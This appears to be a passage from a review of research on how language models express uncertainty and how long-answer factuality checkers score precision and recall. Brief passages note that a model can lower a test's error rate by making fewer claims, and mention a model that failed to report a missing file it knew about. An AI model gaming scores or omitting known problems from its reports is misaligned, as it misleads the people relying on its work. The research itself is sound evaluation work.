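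In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the human raters with three small language models. They inserted hedges into sentences that nobody could verify and had each model rate each sentence three times for how confident it sounded. The ratings give each hedge an average and a spread. The spread matters because a phrase that all readers place near 0.6 is a clearer signal than one that half place at 0.3 and half at 0.9.

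To hedge a new answer, the system first estimates how likely it is to be right, for example by sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree. If 12 give March 1942, the raw confidence is 0.60. A correction learned from questions with known answers might lower this to 0.45 if the model tends to be overconfident. The system then finds the five hedges whose ratings are closest to the corrected confidence, and another model works suitable wording into the answer.

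When the method estimated confidence from agreement between samples, calibration error fell by 50% on exam questions, 59% on reading questions and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. A second measure, how much a reader would have to revise their impression on learning the truth, fell by only 22% on the exam questions but by 66% on each of the other two sets. The method also did better than just asking a model to hedge.

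The same three small models rated the hedges for the list and judged the finished answers, so the system may have learned which wording those models rate as confident. Yeh and colleagues compared the panel's ratings with human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but their study, unlike Band's, did not have people make forecasts from the rewritten answers.

### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

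Without such methods, models' hedges carry limited information. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many didn't contradict it. For each hedge, they then averaged this confidence over the sentences that contained it.

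A model didn't have to use "perhaps" as people do to count as consistent. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, it would still count, and a reader could learn its habits. The table shows how far the average confidence for a hedge was from the model's confidence in individual sentences, on new questions of the same kind and on questions of other kinds. It also shows how well the ranking of hedges by confidence carried over between sets of questions, where 1 means the same order.

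| Model | Error, same kind | Error, other kinds | Ranking | Ranking without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, the ranking looked stable mainly because it included sentences with no hedge. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than whether it says "probably" or "possibly". The error also grew on other kinds of question, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, so someone who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject could be badly misled in another.

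A low error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was only 0.12 on other kinds of question, but its hedges differed very little in average confidence. If "probably" and "possibly" mean about the same thing, their meanings are easy to predict but tell the reader little.

Models also hedge too rarely. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to answer decisively rather than express doubt, and that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when a reader may most need those explanations. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) attributes some of the overconfidence to preference training, because raters probably find confident answers more helpful.

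Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to attach a number to each sentence that matches its internal confidence. The model also predicts how many of its numbers will match. If 80% match and it predicted 50%, its prediction scores

1 − (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.91

When an answer's numbers match better than its group's average, training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 plus this score. A perfect prediction would double it, so being off by 30 points reduces the multiplier only slightly. Liu and colleagues report that this feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

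Another model then turns the numbers into hedges suited to the reader, so developers can change the style without repeating the training. Human evaluators judged how natural, varied, helpful and suitable the hedges were, and preferred this method to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons. Their ratings of the wording don't show that readers made better decisions.

A model can express its internal confidence accurately and still be wrong. If it gives the same wrong birth date in every sample, its internal confidence is high, and an honest report of that confidence would contain no hedge. Liu and colleagues therefore also reward accuracy and ordinary calibration.

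### How people read hedges, and what too many cost

The effect of even a well-chosen hedge depends on the reader. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on models' answers in every language tested, but that their patterns of reliance differ. The models' wording also varies by language. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of the uncertainty expressions were weak, while 80% of those in its Mandarin answers strengthened the claim, compared with 42% in English. Hedges chosen for English readers may therefore convey the wrong level of confidence when translated.

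If a model hedges every claim equally, readers can't tell which ones are doubtful. Band and colleagues point out that this could happen even with no calibration error, if the model attached its average accuracy to every claim. The six claims from the stopping-threshold example are, on average, 77% likely to be true. If the model marks each of them "77% likely", a reader with a threshold of 75% accepts all six and gets an expected 0.52 points. If it writes "possibly" before each one and the reader takes that to mean 50%, the reader rejects all six and gets 0 points. If the model instead gives each claim its own accurate probability, the reader accepts the first four and gets an expected 2.52 points.

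Band and colleagues' reward can detect this failure, but calibration error can't. If readers judge each claim true or false and accept the stated probabilities, hedging every claim equally gets an average reward of −0.54 per claim, while giving each claim its own confidence gets −0.41.

Needless hedges can also make people distrust reliable claims, as some blind participants' reactions to speculative image descriptions suggest. If a model assigns 98% confidence to a birthplace and 60% to a birth date, it should state the birthplace plainly and hedge only the date.

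## Scoring how much a long answer should say

An AI can delete a doubtful claim, make it vaguer or hedge it, and each choice changes how much the answer tells its reader. To find out whether the answer improved, a tester has to measure both its accuracy and its detail, then decide how much each should count.

### How automatic checkers work

Most tests of long answers use a checker that splits the answer into claims and has a language model compare each claim with evidence. FActScore, published in 2023, uses Wikipedia as its evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore marks it as unsupported because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. Splitting can also produce a claim that Hackford directed "the film", which nobody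 can check without knowing which film.

SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself and drops claims irrelevant to the question. A model then writes a Google query, looks at the results and writes another, up to five times, before it judges the claim. VeriScore builds on SAFE but extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues built for their study of answer length, checks each claim against a Wikipedia page first. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search.

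Zhao and colleagues compared three of these checkers with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 786 claims from biographies.

| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

BAFE's designers suggest that it does better with fewer searches because a Wikipedia page gives more context than Google's short extracts, and because repeated searches mostly return the same results. But they ran the comparison themselves. Their annotators could also use the whole web, while FActScore's original annotators had to rely on chosen Wikipedia pages, so some of FActScore's low agreement comes from judging it by a standard it wasn't built for.

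Agreement rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims are true. If 90% are true, a checker that accepted every claim would agree with the annotators 90% of the time and never find an error.

### A target number of claims

Precision alone favors short answers, so SAFE added a measure of recall. The tester chooses a number, K, and an answer with K supported claims gets full marks for recall:

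recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K then combines recall with precision in the same way as the joint score for image descriptions:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and another makes 60 claims, 45 of them supported. Their precision is 90% and 75%, and which one scores higher depends on K.

| K | 18 of 20 supported | 45 of 60 supported |
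|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The short answer scores higher when K is 20, and the long one does at any K above 22. By choosing K, the tester largely decides how much an answer should say before any model writes one.

Under the stopping rule, the ranking of the same two answers depends on how much harm an error does. If a true claim earns 1 point and an error loses c points, the short answer scores 18 − 2c and the long one 45 − 15c. The long answer is better when c is less than about 2.1. When c is 3, the short answer scores 12 and the long one 0, although F1@64 puts the long one far ahead. K does not depend on c, so F1@K ranks the answers the same way for a casual reader and a lawyer.

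F1@K also implies a stopping threshold, which is half the current score until an answer has K supported claims, as with the joint score. For the short answer, that is 0.45 when K is 20 and 0.21 when K is 64. A threshold of 0.21 suits a reader for whom an error does about a quarter as much harm as a true claim does good. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more certain than the answer's average claim. The best strategy is therefore to guess freely until the answer has K supported claims and then add almost nothing, whatever the question is.

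K can be set to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that this makes the standard depend on the models under test. If preference training makes models wordier, K rises and a concise answer scores lower even though it hasn't changed. The paper also points out that how many facts an answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

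The number of claims also depends on how the checker splits the text. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that precision scores change with the splitting method. A splitter that turns "born in Birmingham, England" into two claims, one for the city and one for the country, brings the answer closer to K without telling the reader anything more.

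### Weighing claims by importance

F1@K gives a person's profession and their middle name equal weight. Wanner and colleagues use the question of how many planets the solar system has to show what this misses. One answer gives the number as eight and lists the planets. A second lists them without giving the number, and a third gives the number as nine. All three get high precision and recall because the number is only one claim among many.

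To find out how common this problem is, they had a language model write long answers to 6,733 questions from six existing sets. The model then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece made false. FActScore gave the original and incomplete answers about the same score, because precision doesn't measure omissions, and it scored the false ones only about 5% to 7% lower.

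Their alternative, VITAL, has GPT-4o label every claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not the claim is true. To find omissions, it also lists facts from source documents and labels them vital or okay. VITAL precision is the share of an answer's vital claims that are supported, and VITAL recall is the share of the vital facts that the answer contains. Replies to questions with a single correct answer averaged about 22 claims, of which about four were vital. One false vital claim in such a reply therefore lowers ordinary precision by under 5 percentage points and VITAL precision by about 23.

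Wanner and colleagues report that VITAL detects errors in key information more reliably than the older measures. However, the altered answers are a fairly rough test. One false answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo led says he led the Sioux but still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. Removing the key information from answers to open-ended questions also removed more than one might expect, 31% of their claims, including many that GPT-4o rated less important, so even an unweighted recall score should drop. Language models also decided what to remove and what counts as vital, so VITAL may partly measure a preference that the models share.

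VITAL can also flag any answer that leaves out even one vital fact. That works for the planets, but open-ended questions had about ten vital facts each. An answer with an independent 95% chance of including each of ten facts would still be flagged 40% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues grade importance more finely. They retrieve documents about a question, extract facts from them and merge the duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). They rescale both ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's importance. Recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts.

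Suppose a short biography of Grice should contain three facts, to which we give invented ratings. His work as a philosopher of language is rated 5 and 5, which gives it a weight of 2. His post at Oxford is rated 4 and 4, for a weight of 1.5, and his chess playing is rated 2 and 2, for a weight of 0.5. An answer with the first two facts has a weighted recall of 3.5/4, or 87.5%, and an answer with the last two has 2/4, or 50%. Without weights, both would have a recall of 67%.

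Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 questions from LongFact and 200 from another set, LongForm. Models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. But the team used the importance ratings to study which facts models include, not to re-rank the models. Wanner and colleagues compared scoring methods rather than models, so neither study shows that counting importance would change a leaderboard's rankings.

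Adding unweighted recall to precision changed how the six models ranked. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked last on precision, first on recall and fourth on the combined score. Llama 3.1 8B fell from third on precision to fifth on the combined score.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better factuality. Their LongFact results for two models show why. The claim counts here are estimates from the reported ratios.

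| | Claims per answer | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4 |

Gemini wrote over 20 more claims per answer, but its recall rose by less than 2 points. Since each question had about seven reference facts, that gain is roughly one extra fact for every eight answers. On the biographies, Llama 3.1 8B wrote more claims than GPT-4o mini but covered 5.0% of the facts, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4o mini.

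These comparisons are between different models, which also differ in what they know. They show that wordier models don't necessarily give more complete answers, but they can't show what a given model gains by writing more.

The precision that Jafari and colleagues report is also closer to a measure of overlap with the passages they retrieved than to a measure of truth. They count a claim as supported only if those passages confirm it, and most claims were neither confirmed nor contradicted. GPT-4o mini's biographies had a precision of 13.3%, and none of the six models did better than 14.1%. GPT-4o's biographies had scored above 90% with BAFE, and the smaller model is unlikely to be that much worse. This way of scoring also weakens their conclusion that models are better at precision than at recall, which doesn't hold for three of the six models on LongFact.

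### HalluHard and the effect of web search

Models had nearly mastered some older tests by 2026. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite an unsupported-claim rate of about 1% on LongFact for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, even without web search. They suggest that such tests favor well-documented topics. Their own test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. In every subject except programming, models must cite sources for their factual claims, and the judge checks those citations.

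Requiring citations exposes errors that a search for matching text could miss. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says the reference answers should not change over time. HalluHard counts a claim as unsupported if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the model attributes to it.

The judge therefore has to read the sources. For each claim, it searches the web, opens a few pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, repeating this until it has enough evidence or has done five rounds. SAFE checks claims against only the extracts in Google's results, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is further down the page.

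Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours annotating roughly 120 claims about research papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. HalluHard's judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven claims. The designers of the winning checker again ran the comparison.

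When the test launched in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, at about 30%. The table gives the percentage of checked claims that were unsupported, except for programming, where it gives the percentage of answers with at least one invented package, import or function call.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
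| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved Opus's average and lowered GPT-5.2's by 16 points, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. Both models are now out of date, so the effect of search is more useful than the averages themselves. A claim counted as unsupported may still be true, because a model can state a correct fact and attribute it to the wrong paper.

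Search did more to stop models from inventing sources than from misreporting them. On the research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while its rate of claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing general sources, which are easier to report correctly but may tell an expert less.

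In the subjects with citations, later answers in a conversation had more unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, but they found that only 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. Follow-up questions also take a model deeper into one topic, and GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate when it had to go deeper, even though planted errors hardly spread.

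Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model remembers a little about an obscure paper, enough to prompt a guess. A long answer probably reaches such half-known material just after the model runs out of reliable facts.

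HalluHard doesn't score detail. Its judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. A model can still gain by saying less, because a random sample has the same expected precision as the whole answer. This contradicts Fan and colleagues, who argue that the sampling prevents such gains. If a model makes only five safe claims, its rate of unsupported claims is 0%. If it adds fifteen more, four of them unsupported, its expected rate is 20%, however many claims the judge samples.

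The test can also miss an improvement in detail. On the legal questions, giving Opus more time to reason raised the number of different sources it cited from 734 to 1,073, while its rate of unsupported claims fell from 46.2% to 44.8%. If the extra sources were relevant, the longer answers were clearly better, but the score barely changed.

### Testing the stopping decision itself

An answer's average precision depends mostly on what the model knows, so testing when the model stops requires checking the claims on either side of the stopping point.

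The last claims a model includes should still be worth making. Suppose the answers with 20 and 60 claims came from one model, and the long one began with the same 20 claims. Then 27 of the extra 40 claims, or 67.5%, would have support. For a reader with a threshold of 0.75, the long answer is too long, even though its overall precision is exactly 75%. FActScore, VeriScore and HalluHard don't report precision by position, and neither does CHAIR, the measure of invented objects in image descriptions. The experiments on biography length and on each fifth of a summary come closer to doing so. But position is only a rough guide to which claims are doubtful, because a model can put a doubtful birth date in its first sentence. A better test would also examine the claims with the lowest model confidence.

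Checker errors matter more for these claims than for the average. Suppose 80% of the last claims are true, and the checker confirms 85% of true claims and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. Measured precision is then

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 70%

A tester with a threshold of 75% would wrongly conclude that the model should have stopped sooner. If people check a sample of the claims, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct the result. The test also needs many answers, because telling a true rate of 70% from a threshold of 75% with reasonable confidence takes over 300 claims, and one answer has only a few at the end.

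A model can also stop too soon, so a test should find out what it would have said next. The tester can have it continue, then check whether the new claims are true and relevant to the question. The recall measures of Jafari and of Wanner and colleagues find important facts that an answer left out, but they don't show whether the model knew them. If it didn't, it was right to leave them out. The model that failed to report a missing file did know the file was missing, because it had just tried to open it.

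Saying too much and saying too little can both be measured by one number, the difference between a model's score and the best score it could have got from the claims available to it. In the example with six claims and a threshold of 0.75, the best choice is to stop after four, which earns an expected 2.52 points. A model that makes all six claims is expected to score 2.00 points less, and one that stops after two is expected to score 0.80 less. A more knowledgeable model would have a higher best score, but knowledge alone would not improve its result on this measure.

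Comparing two models, or one model before and after training, requires equally detailed answers. Chen and colleagues measure detail by the number of correct facts rather than by word count, because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims. F1@K merges detail and precision into one figure, so a precise answer with few facts can get the same score as a detailed answer with more errors. The curves that Goren and colleagues used to compare deleting claims with making them vaguer are better for this comparison, because they show the error rate at each level of remaining information.

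Finally, a model should say less when the penalty for errors is higher. A tester could request the same biography three times, stating that a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 1, then 3, then 9. The confidence thresholds for including a claim are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so the answers should get shorter and their least certain claims should become more reliable. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues ran this kind of test with short questions, while AA-Omniscience subtracts points for errors without telling models how many. For long answers, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Gong and colleagues in which users requested a level of accuracy. That request is less precise than a penalty because the training applied the level to the whole answer rather than to each claim.
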